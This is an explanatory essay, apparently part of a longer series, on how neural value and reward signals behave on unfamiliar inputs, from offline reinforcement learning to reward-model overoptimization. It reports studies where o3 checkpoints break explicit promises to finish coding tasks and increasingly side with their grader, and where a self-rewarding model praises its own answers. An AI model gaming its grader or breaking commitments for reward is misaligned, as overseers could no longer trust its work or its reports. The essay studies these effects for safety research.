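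Another possibility is that models are usually near the top of their range already. When Gilg and colleagues steered only one of two harmless tasks, lowering its value made the model reject it every time, but raising its value made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. They suggest that most ordinary tasks already have high values. OLMo's unsteered descriptions of the zones were also mildly positive. But a ceiling can't fully explain the self-steering result, because positive steering made OLMo favor a zone more strongly.

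Models may also process good and bad states in different layers. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) replaced the activations for a neutral message with those for good or bad news, one layer at a time, in three small models. Bad news had its largest effect 14% to 27% of the way through the network, usually in a single dominant layer. The effect of good news peaked between 53% and 66% and was more spread out across layers. A vector added at one layer might therefore capture less of a positive state than of a negative one. But Berg and Kaiser steered halfway through the network, which is closer to the peak for good news, so it's unclear that their method would favor negative states.

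The design of the test may explain part of the asymmetry too. OLMo decided whether to remove a negative state while in it, but decided whether to bring back a positive one after the steering had stopped. An assistant in a configuration session also has good reason not to apply undocumented changes that nobody requested.

Once positive steering returned in the second round, the model could keep it by doing nothing and could not use the tool to increase it, so from then on a model that valued the state would have behaved much like one that was indifferent to it. In a fairer comparison, positive steering would stop unless the model acted to keep it, just as negative steering continued unless the model acted to end it. Even then, the result would not show whether the model experiences anything in these states.

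## Value networks asked about actions they have no data on

Nobody had trained OLMo to raise its own valence reading, but many reinforcement learning systems choose whichever action scores highest on a value network, which estimates how much reward an action will bring. The scores they find outside the training range depend on how networks behave there, and researchers have reported two very different patterns.

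### When inputs merely drift

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, including photographs, skin lesions, faces and product reviews. They then tested the networks on less familiar inputs, such as sketches instead of photographs. They measured unfamiliarity by how well a small classifier could distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs.

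The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the networks' predictions came to the best constant guess, the one a network would make without seeing its input. For a network trained to predict a number using squared error, this guess is the average of the training answers. The pattern held for three training losses and for both image and text networks.

Familiar inputs produce activations that lie mostly along a few directions, which the next layer's weights pick up. An unfamiliar input's activations lie partly along other directions, so less of the signal gets through, and it weakens further at each layer. If each of five layers passed on 60% of the usual signal, only 8% would be left. The output then comes mostly from the biases, fixed numbers that each layer adds whatever the input is. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the biases alone produced roughly the best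 constant guess.

This tendency can make a value signal cautious. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each of eleven options from a small photograph. Naming one of ten classes earned +1 if it was right and −4 if it was wrong, and abstaining earned 0. A blind guess is right one time in ten, so the predicted reward for each class, ignoring the photograph, would be 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. As the researchers added noise to the photographs, the predictions moved toward these constant values and the network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier, trained only to name the right class, almost never abstained. The caution depends on the reward scheme. If wrong answers had earned 0, the constant value for each class would have been +0.1, and abstaining would have had no advantage.

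Two kinds of input were exceptions to this pattern. Adversarially altered digits produced larger activations than ordinary digits and moved predictions away from the constant. Faces covered in random speckle did the same in a network that predicts age. The network predicted higher ages as the speckle increased, perhaps because it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. Blurring the same faces moved predictions toward the constant as usual.

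Newer theory supports the general finding for another type of network. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves, under an assumption about how attention behaves far from the data, that certain models for tabular data give the same prediction for every sufficiently distant input. That constant prediction can still be wrong. *Exactness at Inference* describes falling back to a constant as in some respects more dangerous than a runaway prediction, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible, middling number.

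### Straight lines and full confidence

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* describes a different pattern in plain ReLU networks. Almost immediately outside the training data, their predictions became straight lines along any direction away from the origin, with linear fits explaining more than 99% of the variation. Each ReLU unit is either off or passes on a straight line, so once units stop switching on or off, the network's output is a sum of straight lines.

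Linear extrapolation is correct if the true function is linear and the training data extend in every direction. When one input variable was always positive in training, or never changed, networks often extrapolated wrongly even though the true function was linear. Reinforcement learning data are likely to have such gaps, because whoever collected them usually preferred some actions to others.

Linear extrapolation can also make a classifier overconfident. Suppose the scores for two classes differ by 0.5α when an input is multiplied by α. Softmax then gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.5α)), which is 62% at α = 1 and 99.9% at α = 14. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that under a mild condition the confidence of a ReLU classifier approaches 100% along almost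 every direction. When they scaled up images of random noise, a network trained on handwritten digits typically reached 99.9% confidence at a factor of 1.5, while networks trained on three other datasets needed factors of 8 to 28.

These results are consistent with those of Kang and colleagues because the inputs depart from the training data in different ways. A sketch or a noisy photograph has ordinary pixel values in an unfamiliar arrangement, so it activates the network less strongly. Multiplying an image by ten keeps the arrangement and makes the activations roughly ten times as large.

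Many newer networks include layer normalization, which rescales activations to a standard size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that, in infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent, one such layer keeps predictions bounded however far the input is from the training data. In the small networks they tested, predictions quickly levelled off with the layer and continued in a straight line without it. The bound limits how high a predicted value can go, but it doesn't determine which action gets the highest value.

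### A maximum inside the training target

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything for itself. Each record contains a state s, the action a that somebody took there, the reward r that followed, and the next state s′. The value network's estimate, written Q(s, a), is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. Training moves this estimate toward

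r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state. The dataset contains the reward for the action somebody took but usually nothing about most of the alternatives, so the network's own estimates of their values become part of its training target.

Taking the maximum over actions turns errors that average to zero into a consistent overestimate. Suppose there are ten unseen actions, each truly worth 0, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates average 0, which is correct, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. With 100 actions, the highest would average about 2.51, and with 1,000, about 3.24. In real networks, similar actions have similar errors, so the overestimate from 1,000 actions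 may be closer to that from a few dozen independent ones.

The overestimate also affects which action the agent takes. If the data contain one action that is reliably worth 1, at least one of the ten worthless actions scores above it 82% of the time. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that estimates are more uncertain for unfamiliar actions, so large errors are more likely. Taking the maximum therefore tends to select the actions with the least data.

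The error then feeds back into the next round of training. Suppose all rewards are 0, γ is 0.99, and every state has ten such actions. The first round moves the estimates to about 0.99 × 1.54 = 1.52. If the network generalizes from the actions in the data to the unseen ones, the estimates for the unseen actions rise by the same amount, and the next maximum is taken over these higher estimates. The estimates reach 3.03 after two rounds and 14.6 after ten, and level off near 152, although the true values are all 0.

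The estimates level off only because the errors stay the same size. If the best-looking unseen action instead always scores 5% above the known ones, each round multiplies the estimates by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04. After 500 rounds they are about 260 million times as large.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the same two stages: maximization selects overestimated values, and training on the network's own estimates spreads the error. An agent that can act in the world corrects the error when it tries the overrated action, gets a lower reward than it expected and lowers its estimate. Overestimation can also help such an agent by making it explore. An offline agent can't try the action, so it never gets the reward that would correct its estimate.

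### Experts' data and beginners' mistakes

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, tested this with a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. Its actions are amounts of force at its joints, so no program can list them all. Instead, a second network, the actor, learns by gradient ascent to produce actions that the value network scores highly. The learner therefore runs its own search for high-scoring inputs, as an experimenter did to make the optimized images.

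They trained offline agents on three kinds of data, with these results:

- The first dataset was the full record of another agent's training, a million steps with a lot of random variation in the actions. The offline agent's value estimates were highly unstable and it performed poorly.
- In the second experiment, two agents with the same algorithm learned at the same time from the same data, but only one of them controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial.
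- The third dataset came from an expert agent. The offline agent soon chose actions the expert never took, "under the guise of optimistic extrapolation", and its value estimates diverged.

The second experiment is the most informative, because neither the algorithm nor the data can explain the gap between the two agents. The agent choosing the actions saw the results of its own mistakes, while the other agent made different mistakes and never saw their results.

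More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated running robot on varying amounts of expert data. The value network predicted very large positive rewards, but the agent earned negative ones. The discrepancy remained with larger datasets, since more expert data mostly repeats good actions and includes few bad ones.

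Value networks can also fail when there are only a few possible actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested several methods on Atari games, where each action is one of a small number of joystick moves. The existing methods did worse than the player that had collected the data, and the methods that performed best also had stable value estimates.

Fujimoto and colleagues restricted the agent to actions similar to those in the dataset. A generator trained on the dataset proposes actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value after a small adjustment. In every task, this agent matched or outperformed the one that collected the data, and its value estimates remained stable. When the data came from an expert, though, imitating the expert worked even better.

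### Lowering the estimates on purpose

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the value network instead of restricting the agent. They added a penalty to the usual training error:

α × (average Q over actions the agent favors − average Q over actions in the data)

Reducing this penalty lowers the estimates for attractive actions missing from the data and raises the estimates for actions in the data. When the agent favors the same actions as the data, the two averages cancel. The number α sets the correction's strength. The paper proves that a large enough α keeps the predicted value of the agent's behavior at or below its true value, although the proof doesn't cover deep networks in general.

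The paper measured how far predictions exceeded the reward the hopping robot earned. One alternative was to train several value networks and use the lowest of their estimates, a common precaution against overestimation.

| Source of the data | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks | Conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mediocre agent | 26 trillion too high | 885,000 too high | 7 too low |
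| A mixture of agents | 15 million too high | 2,470 too high | 11 too low |
| A mediocre agent and an expert | 3.7 million too high | 24,050 too high | 43 too low |

Taking the lowest of several estimates helps only where the networks disagree. If all 20 estimates slope upward beyond the data, the lowest one does too.

Behavior improved along with the estimates. On a scale where experts score around 100, an uncorrected method scored 0.8 with the mediocre agent's data, imitation scored 29 and the conservative method scored 58. The correction mattered much less when the data came from random actions. For the running robot, the uncorrected method scored 30.5 with random data and the conservative method scored 35.4, while with expert data they scored −1.9 and 104.8. Random behavior covers many actions, so the data can correct more of the network's estimates.

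### What later work found at the edge

*SMAC* (2026) still describes errors in value estimates as the main problem that offline methods try to overcome. *RankQ* (2026) reports that overestimating the value of unseen actions can still make training collapse.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) contains the clearest recent measurements. The researchers trained a value network on each of four datasets, then searched for the action with the highest estimated value in each state. They measured action size as a fraction of the largest size allowed.

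| Dataset | Actions in the data | Highest-value action | With layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Simple maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The actions with the highest estimated values were almost always at the limit of what the robot could do. The training targets in this test used only actions from the data, so the estimates had not been inflated by feedback from maximizing over actions. Extrapolation alone was enough to put the highest estimates at the limit. Layer normalization limits how high the estimates can go, but it made almost no difference to where the highest ones were.

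The results agree across a hopping robot, a hand and two mazes, which is easier to explain by the way networks extrapolate than by the tasks. Full force may sometimes be the right action, though, and the table doesn't include the rewards that the extreme actions would have earned.

The paper's remedy is to also train the network to give the lowest possible value to impossible actions, 100 to 1,000 times beyond the allowed limit. The estimates should then decline, or at least stop rising, between the data and those extreme actions. Combined with layer normalization and larger rewards, this approach matched or outperformed earlier methods on a range of standard tasks.

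Conservative estimates can be too low. *RankQ* points out that nothing limits how far the 2020 method can lower the value of an unseen action. After long training, those values can fall so steeply that they destabilize the agent's learning. An agent that later acts in the world would also start out underestimating actions that might be good.

Another approach leaves the value network unchanged but limits the actions it chooses from. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one network learns only to imitate the data and proposes a set of actions, and the value network picks one of them when the agent acts. The agent misses any better action that isn't proposed, but it avoids training an actor against the value network, which would amplify the value network's errors.

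Value networks can make errors even when no action is extreme. In *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an ordinary value network gave high scores to places in a maze that were close to the goal in a straight line but separated from it by a wall. A different design, whose estimates better matched the time needed to reach the goal, largely avoided this mistake. A penalty on impossible actions might not help here, because standing on the wrong side of a wall is ordinary behavior.

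### Drifting inputs and chosen inputs

Hein and colleagues compared image classifiers' confidence on unfamiliar inputs before and after optimizing those inputs to raise it. They first recorded the classifiers' average confidence on smoothed random noise. They then adjusted each noise image by gradient ascent, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The adjusted images still looked like noise.

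| Training images | Confidence on real images | On noise | On searched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 46% | 100% |
| House numbers | 98% | 72% | 100% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 95% | 83% | 100% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 75% | 61% | 100% |

On average, the classifiers were less sure about noise than about real images, as Kang and colleagues would predict. But nearly every noise image had another close to it that the classifier was certain about, so the average doesn't limit the maximum. Similarly, the average estimate for the ten unseen actions was exactly right, and the error appeared only when the agent picked the action with the highest estimate.

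Reverting to a constant would fully protect an agent only if every unfamiliar input received the same score, and that score was lower than the score of something good in the data. If the scores vary at all, a search can look for the inputs that score higher. Adversarial digits show that a search can also undo the mechanism behind the reversion, by finding inputs that the weights pick up strongly.

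The network that learned to abstain was safer partly because it had no control over the photographs. It could choose only among eleven answers, and noise moved its estimates for the ten risky ones toward −3.5, well below the 0 for abstaining. In the hopping robot, the action is an input to the value network, so the agent chooses part of what the network evaluates. This kind of agent does seek out the extremes of its own value signal, although it is built to obtain reward in the world.

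Hein and colleagues found that training classifiers on ordinary noise gave little protection against a search for noise that raises their confidence. When they trained new classifiers to give low confidence on noise, confidence on ordinary noise fell to chance level for all four kinds of image, but confidence on noise found by the search stayed above 94% for three of them. It fell to between 1% and 16% only when the researchers repeated the search during training and trained the classifiers to give low confidence on the results. An agent that acts in the world gets a similar correction each time it tries an overrated action and the result is worse than predicted. Even the classifiers trained on searched noise could reach 99.9% confidence when the researchers multiplied the noise by a large enough factor, which took it outside the region searched during training.

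## Language models trained against a learned reward

An agent that acts in the world learns from the results when it has overrated an action, but a language model trained on a reward model's scores usually doesn't, because those scores are the only results it receives. If the reward model overrates some kind of text, training makes that text more common, and the scores stay too high until somebody collects new judgements.

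### From comparisons to a policy

To build a reward model, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then take a language model, add an output that gives each response a single number r, and fit these numbers to the choices with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r for A − r for B)))

If A's score is 1 higher, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, 88%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. As with the utilities fitted to language models' choices, the scores have no natural zero. People mostly compare responses that an existing model wrote, and those responses form the reward model's training range.

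The developers next freeze the reward model and use it to optimize the responses of the policy, which is the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score, so the policy doesn't change. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by training it on the reward model's scores.

Both methods move the output away from what the policy originally produced. Researchers usually measure this distance by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the optimized system's responses, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. If the system now produces only one in twenty of its former responses, each 20 times as probable as before, the divergence is log 20, or about 3. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n for any reward model.

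### How true reward rises and falls

Human judgements are too expensive for measuring response quality at many levels of optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 models against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

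The proxy score kept rising, eventually in a roughly straight line when plotted against d, the square root of the divergence. The gold score, which stands for true reward, rose and then fell. Two formulas described it well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast the gain erodes. Larger proxies had a smaller β. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the true reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

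As an illustration, let α be 1 for both methods, and let β be 0.2 for best-of-n and 0.4 for reinforcement learning.

| d | Responses needed for best-of-n | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0.80 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 196 billion | 0 | 1.78 |

With best-of-n, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, and the whole gain is lost at d = 5. Reaching d = 5 would take 196 billion responses, however, and even 60,000 responses lower the true reward only to 1.16. Best-of-n therefore loses little true reward in practice, because larger losses would require too many responses.

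With reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.5 and returns to zero at d = 12.2. Under this formula, the gain always disappears at e (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows in proportion to the steps. If both patterns hold that far, training for about 2.7 times the ideal number of steps would undo all the benefit.

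The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Comparing the two methods at the same d is also misleading, because reinforcement learning needs far more divergence for the same improvement.

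The curves are averages, and scores on single questions are less regular. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top choice was about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Among 30,000, the top choice was a definition of a pothole, and both scores were high again.

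Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, where both the reward and the noise follow bell curves and the noise has a quarter of the reward's variance. Then responses that score 5 points above average on the proxy have a true reward 4 points above average, on average, and those that score 10 points above have a true reward 8 points above. In this case, more optimization always increases the expected true reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the proxy's training range, where the link between the two scores weakens.

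They also tried a larger policy, which gained less from the optimization but peaked at almost the same divergence. They warn that the curves might not hold for models capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

### What penalties and new data achieve

Developers often reduce the reward by a penalty that grows as the policy diverges from the initial policy. In the 2022 experiments, this penalty worked like early stopping, limiting how far the policy moved. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, although this result may depend on the training settings.

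Fresh comparisons should help more. If developers train a new reward model on the current policy's responses, the region the policy has just entered becomes part of the training range. In the example, a single run to d = 4.48 gives a true reward of 1.79. Two runs of 2.24 each, with new comparisons in between, would give 1.52 each, or 3.04 in total. In general, splitting a distance d into k equal rounds adds βd log k to the true reward. Gao and colleagues derived this gain but did not measure it. The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together.

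Overoptimization also occurs in methods that skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true reward. A correction that discouraged long answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

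Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer should optimize with a given number of comparisons. In their theory, each response's true reward is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of N draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they can't identify the best of any larger number. A divergence of K also limits the gain, to σ√(2K). Together these give

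gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Divergence much beyond log(pM) is wasted, and more data raises the limit slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. When the gold labels contained no noise, √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. For the smallest proxy, log M fit almost as well, so the evidence for the square root comes from the larger proxies. They produced the policies by best-of-n sampling and by reweighting a fixed set of responses, and left reinforcement learning and human judges to future work.

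In their proof, overoptimization wastes effort but does no harm, because the ideal reward model gives an average score to any response its training data gives no information about. A real reward model can score such a response highly, as the value networks did with unfamiliar actions, and optimizing for that score can lower the true reward.

### Pleasant pictures of unpleasant scenes

A reward model can also rank options wrongly when all of them look ordinary. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied reward models that score pictures made by image generators. They took 300 everyday captions and had a language model rewrite each one to ask for qualities people usually dislike, such as blur, murky light or a lonely mood. A generator made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version, and the reward models scored both against the rewritten version.

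| Scoring model | Preferred the picture that fit the prompt better |
|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| CLIP-L (not trained on preferences) | 91.3% |
| BLIP-L (not trained on preferences) | 96.5% |

A large language model labeled which picture fit better, and people who checked the labels mostly agreed with them. HPSv3 did worse than guessing. Several of the reward models started out as networks like CLIP-L and BLIP-L, which only measure how well a picture matches a text. Training on preferences therefore seems to have weakened an ability that these networks already had.

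A likely reason is that the prettier picture is usually also the better match for an ordinary prompt. Comparisons on ordinary prompts therefore can't show whether people are rewarding beauty or a good match, much as smooth photographs couldn't distinguish two sets of weights for the four-pixel unit. Comparisons on prompts that ask for an ugly picture can tell the two apart.

Generators can pick up the same bias in training. DanceFlux is a version of the generator Flux Dev trained partly to raise its HPSv2.1 score. When the prompt changed from the ordinary caption to the unpleasant one, HPSv3's rating of the pictures fell by 3.2 points for Flux Dev but only 1.1 for DanceFlux. In about 64% of cases, DanceFlux's picture from the unpleasant prompt fit that prompt no better than its picture from the ordinary caption did. But another generator, whose developers used PickScore as the reward, followed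 the unpleasant prompts about as often as its original version did.

Guo and colleagues also had reward models score paintings. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while attractive AI-generated pictures often get 10 to 15. This is weaker evidence of a bias against gloom, because the reward models were trained mostly on photographs and AI images, so any painting may fall outside the range they saw in training. Guo and colleagues consider the low scores harmful whatever the cause, because they make generators less likely to produce such styles.

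Optimizing this kind of reward leads to a sunny street when somebody asked for a bleak one. This is harder to notice than static or nonsense would be, and many users would call the result an improvement.

### When a model sets its own reward

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes training a model without an outside judge, by rewarding an answer when it agrees with the model's other answers to the same question. On difficult mathematics, this quickly brought the model close to the level reached by training on the correct answers.

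Agreement among a model's answers is a useful signal only where the model is already right more often than wrong. If it answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, rewarding the majority answer strengthens the correct one. On a question it answers correctly only 40% of the time, the same rule strengthens the mistake. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes this as a cycle in which a confidently wrong model gives its own errors high rewards and so reinforces them.

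*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) removed even the requirement to agree. Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about its own nature, its welfare and moral dilemmas. After each answer, the experimenter asked it for a reward from 0 to 9 without giving criteria. In 30 runs, the experimenter told the model when asking that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. In another 30, the experimenter asked only what reward the answer deserved.

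The number served as the reward for the answer. The reply containing the number earned a reward only for being valid, so training did not directly teach the model to give high numbers. Training could still favor answers that the model tends to rate highly.

All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet the trained models behaved differently. Some produced text claiming human-like feelings, and others wrote about bliss or love for the universe. One wrote like a party loyalist, and another produced incoherent strings of hyphenated words. One learned to include praise for its answer in the answer itself, as in "Here is a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10." The trained models gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China, while the original model always identified itself as Qwen.

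The method of training may explain part of this variety. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, and training compared each answer's reward with the group average. If 15 answers get a 9 and one gets an 8, training makes the lower-rated answer less likely, whatever the reason for its rating. Before training, the model already tended to rate its own answers highly, giving a 9 in 42 of the 71 cases where it named a single number. Small chance differences in ratings could therefore set the direction of training early on, and the model they had changed would then produce the later ratings. Similarly, the searches for images that maximize a unit ended in different pictures when they started from different noise.

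Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project, used just one small model, and did not test which design choices mattered. The original model always denied having feelings. Many of the trained models claimed to have them, but those claims need particular care because many of these models would say yes to any question. The experiment does show that a self-assigned reward needn't lead to bliss, or to any one extreme. Bliss was only one result among many, even though the model's own ratings changed its weights, whereas OLMo's weights stayed fixed in the self-steering test.

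### Turner's objection

In most of these cases, something outside the model did the maximizing. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has argued since 2022 that people too readily assume a trained agent will maximize too. Reward changes a network's parameters during training, but the network need not represent reward or have it as a goal. An agent can also act on its values without searching for whatever scores highest on an internal grader.

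For example, a cook judges dishes by taste, and some chemical might excite the cook's taste receptors more than any food does. The cook doesn't look for it, because the cook wants to make a good dinner and so thinks of soups and roasts. Taste helps the cook choose among those ideas, and the cook's values also affect which ideas come up. If somebody suggested the chemical, the cook could reject it because it isn't dinner, however it would taste.

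On the best-of-n curve, an agent that thinks of six ordinary plans and picks the one it values most has moved only to about d = 1, where true reward is still rising in the example. Even if an absurd plan would maximize its value signal, the six are unlikely to include that plan.

One reply is that planning can provide the missing search. A more capable agent considers more plans, including stranger ones, and needs a way to rank them. The more plans it ranks by a single learned score, the more it resembles best-of-n with a large n. Turner's agent can avoid this only if its values also restrict which plans it generates, or if it can recognize when a plan scores well for a bad reason.

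Further training can also search for high-scoring outputs. DanceFlux doesn't plan and need not represent beauty as a goal, but it makes pretty pictures when asked for bleak ones because training kept whatever changes raised the score. Turner's point about the agent's goals may be entirely correct here, but the output still moves toward what the reward model scores highly.

Training might also teach a model to care about the grader itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, accept that a model can earn high rewards without representing reward, and they propose a test for whether it does represent it. They train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set indicates that the automated grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other indicates that the grader rewards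 honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. A model that ignores the grader should not do what the grader rewards in both cases.

The test was applied to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The models had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
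|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader.

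This effect doesn't seem to occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to say why the results differ.

Even the o3 result concerns an outside grader. A model that tries to please its grader is modeling another system's judgement, which is different from searching for whatever scores highest on its own value signal. Researchers could test for that kind of search by letting a model compare 5, 50 or 500 plans before it acts. If the model ranks plans by one internal score, the chosen plan should read higher on its value direction as the number of plans grows, and an independent measure of quality should eventually fall. If Turner is right about the model,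 quality should level off instead, or the model should reject the strangest plans despite their scores.

In a second test, researchers would tell the model that an option is worthless and only triggers a high reading, then check whether the model still chooses it. The vision models that kept picking euphoric images were never told anything like this. Researchers could repeat both tests on checkpoints from reinforcement learning to see whether further training turns one kind of agent into the other.

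### Noticing when a value stops applying

Penalties and conservative estimates keep a system close to its training data. Alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong thinks this can't be enough for a very capable system, because its own actions will create situations that no person has ever judged. He proposes that a system should detect when its value concepts no longer fit a situation and deliberately extend them.

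In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI that runs a company has learned to raise the company's share price. It develops semi-sentient toy bears grown partly from human brain tissue. The government bans the bears and the company closes, but the shareholders own the only ones, which bring them status and companionship. The share price no longer measures what the shareholders gain, and few people have a settled view on the ethics of making such bears. Armstrong expects most readers to want more information before they judge the plan, and he wants an AI to do the same.

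Armstrong divides the skill into three steps. The system recognizes that a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters, then works out which features the familiar description leaves out, then weighs them and reaches a judgment. The first step alone would be useful, since the system could stop and ask a person. He thinks language models are already good at the third step and poor at the other two.

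Armstrong tried this in one informal trial, using the story that Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped until Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. He described the chicken to a Claude model as a small, pale fellow whom Diogenes was gripping by the neck and calling too stupid to be human. The model's reply noted the likeness to the story but said firmly that the fellow was human and that a chicken would make a better counterexample. A commenter objected that a few words carry much less information than a glance at the scene, so the mistake may come from the description and not from a missing ability. Armstrong replied that automatic descriptions of scenes will also fail in new situations.

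Values are also harder to check than facts. Evidence eventually shows that a prediction was wrong, but no measurement shows that somebody has extended "harm" or "consent" to a new case correctly. People's extensions depend on which analogy they think of first. Armstrong accepts this but argues that people still seldom reach disastrous conclusions, so an AI that extends values at least as well as people do would be good enough. He hopes to guarantee that an AI can do this through a theory of generalization, but he has kept parts of the plan private, so outsiders can't yet assess it.

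The research could also make AI more dangerous, because a system that handles new moral situations better would probably handle other new situations better too. Armstrong agrees, and would rather add the ability to weak systems now than to powerful ones later. Others may doubt that a separate method is necessary, since larger models might learn to extend values from enough examples. Armstrong considers that unreliable, partly because a model could learn what people would want without making it a goal.

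A system that detects unfamiliar situations also relies on a learned signal, so an optimizer can search for plans that both score highly and seem familiar, much as a search found noise that fooled Hein and colleagues' classifiers. Armstrong wants the method's requirements to include resistance to this kind of exploitation.
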